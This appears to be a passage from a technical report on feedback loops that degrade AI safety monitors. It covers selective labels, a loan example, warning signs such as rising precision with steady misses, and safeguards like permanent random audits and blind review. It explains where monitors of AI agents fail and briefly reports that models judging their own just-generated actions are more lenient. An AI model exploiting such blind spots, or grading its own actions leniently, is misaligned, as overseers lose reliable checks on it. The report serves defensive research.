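Here ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails.

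A sharp threshold can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose a model predicts the violation rate for one kind of action. If the prediction is above one half, the operator adds a check that prevents every violation. Otherwise the operator drops the check, and every such action is a violation. If the model predicts 0, the actual rate is 1, so retraining on the latest data gives a prediction of 1. The rate then falls to 0, and the predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1.

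Keeping the old data helps in this example. If each prediction is the average of all the rates so far, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result for learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing at random among all the versions such a method has produced becomes stable in the long run, however the world reacts to the predictions.

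A stable monitor is the best one for the data it produces, but a different monitor might produce better data and make fewer mistakes on that data.

### When labels exist only for accepted cases

The results above assume that the engineer eventually sees every label. In October 2026, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that without this assumption, retraining can end arbitrarily far from the right model, even if the model has no effect on the world.

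Their proof uses an example with two groups, described here as loan applicants. Everybody would repay. In 90% of cases x = −1, and in the other 10% x = 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and it predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0. With every label available, the average loss is

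0.9 × ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises as θ rises, so the best choice is θ = 0. But any model with θ above 0 accepts only the applicants with x = 1, and the lender sees only their repayments. The loss for those applicants is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining gives θ = B. The table shows the result for B = 5.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment, x = 1 | 50% | 99.3% |
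| Predicted repayment, x = −1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Average loss, applicants with x = 1 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.69 | 4.51 |

The model would look nearly perfect to the lender while rejecting 90% of its good customers. The error can be any size because B can be any size.

This example is deliberately extreme. The model cannot represent the truth that both groups always repay, so even the "right" model gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. The example proves that the failure is possible but does not show how common it is. The selection rule is realistic, however, because an organisation follows the same rule when its reviewers label only actions that score above the flagging threshold.

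Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst plausible labels. Accepted cases contribute their ordinary loss. For each rejected case, the engineer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of a positive label, and uses the loss

(loss if the label is 0) + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where Δ is the loss if the label is 1 minus the loss if it is 0. This is never smaller than the expected loss for any probability between l and u. In the two-group example, even the uninformative limits of 0 and 1 stop θ from running away. The total is lowest at θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.11, however large B is.

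Labels from similar cases can narrow the limits on an unlabeled case's probable outcome. Suppose the probability of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between applicants. If accepted applicants two units away from a rejected applicant repay 80% of the time, the rejected applicant's probability of repayment must be between 50% and 100%.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending based on real credit-score data. Each of the 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants, and the lender's decisions changed their later credit scores. The training also penalised differences in average scores between Black and white applicants. Worst-case training came closer than any rival method to the stable model that a lender would reach if it had every applicant's label. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary training on accepted applicants made almost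 no difference, because those data also lacked labels for rejected applicants.

The main difficulty is setting the limit, assumed to be 0.15, because it cannot be estimated from accepted cases alone. The results changed only moderately when the researchers set it up to 50% too high or too low. They also tried estimating it from a few applicants accepted at random. The limit would be harder to set for agents, because two nearly identical commands can have very different consequences. The method reduces the damage from missing labels but still works best with some labels from randomly accepted cases.

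### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is that reported precision rises while random audits keep finding as many misses. In the three-version example above, precision doubled but misses grew from 80 to 102. One audit probably would not detect that growth, since the best 2,000-action plan described earlier had a standard error of 45. But if precision rises over several periods and the pooled audits show no fall in misses, the apparent improvement needs another explanation. Someone may have raised the threshold, which can have the same effect. If nobody did, the operator can test whether reviewers are deferring to the score by hiding it from them for a random part of the flags. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows how large the difference can be.

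A second sign is a shrinking variety of flagged actions. An operator can measure variety by the effective number of kinds:

1 / (sum of the squared share of each kind)

Ten kinds of flag with equal shares give a result of 10. If one kind grows to 91% of the flags and the other nine have 1% each, the result falls to 1.2. Ensign and colleagues' simulations ended in this kind of concentration. Variety can also fall for good reasons, such as when an agent stops making certain mistakes, so the operator should compare the flags with the violations found in random audits. If the audits still find many kinds of violation, the monitor has probably stopped detecting some of them.

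Ming and colleagues describe a way to look for neglected kinds of content without using the filter's verdict. Their system turns each live conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the 10 most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are more unusual than 99% of the training data and groups them by similarity. Staff review each group of at least 30 conversations and decide whether it is a new threat, harmless change or noise. This could also work for agents' actions, but a violation that resembles ordinary work would not stand out.

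### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A permanent random audit protects against most of these loops because the monitor cannot influence which actions are audited. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives a theoretical reason never to stop. In a simplified setting where all cases look alike and only accepted cases reveal their outcomes, a policy that maximises the long-run average reward always accepts some cases, whatever the evidence so far. If a policy stopped accepting cases after an unlucky run of bad outcomes, no new outcomes would arrive to correct the mistake. Stopping can be the best choice if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The argument for continuing is stronger for audits, because accepting a case in Wei's model is risky, while auditing an action that has already run takes only reviewers' time. The audit should include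 actions that standing permissions exempt from monitoring.

Reviewers should judge an action before they see the score, the flag or the second check's verdict. The experiments with annotators and radiologists are good evidence for this. The operator can still use the model's opinion afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text by attributes of its writer, revealed the model's answers only after annotators had made their own judgements. An expert then reviewed disagreements, and in several cases the model had found examples that people had overlooked.

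A fixed test set with labels from such reviewers lets engineers compare every version on the same cases. If they instead test each monitor on the latest reviewed flags, both the cases and the labels may have shifted towards the monitor's own verdicts. In Schroeder and colleagues' results, new labels alone raised a score from 0.47 to 0.79. But a fixed set can also overstate a monitor's performance. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency was strongest when a model judged an action it had just generated, and weak or absent on saved examples from other sources. If a model will monitor its own actions, engineers also need to test it on newly generated ones. A fixed set also won't include new attacks, so engineers should add a separate, dated set for each period and leave the original unchanged.

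Permissions that expire would bring exempted actions back under review. For example, a rule that allows one test command could lapse after 30 days or when the project's access rights change. This proposal is inferred from Anthropic's figures and from how little attention people pay to routine prompts, and no trial cited here tests it directly. A user asked to renew a rule might just click "yes" again, so it would probably work better to send the first few matching actions after expiry to the monitor and a random sample of them to reviewers, and to renew the rule only if neither finds a violation.

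Rules that allow actions could also require more evidence than rules that forbid them. LiSA, the guardrail by Kim and colleagues that learns from users' reports, lets an operator set a separate reliability threshold for each kind of rule. With its cautious estimate at the 5th percentile, a threshold of 80% for refusing would require 13 supporting cases and no contradictions, while a threshold of 95% for allowing would require 58. Those cases need to come from careful reviews, since 58 approvals clicked out of habit would make a rule produced by the feedback loop look well supported.
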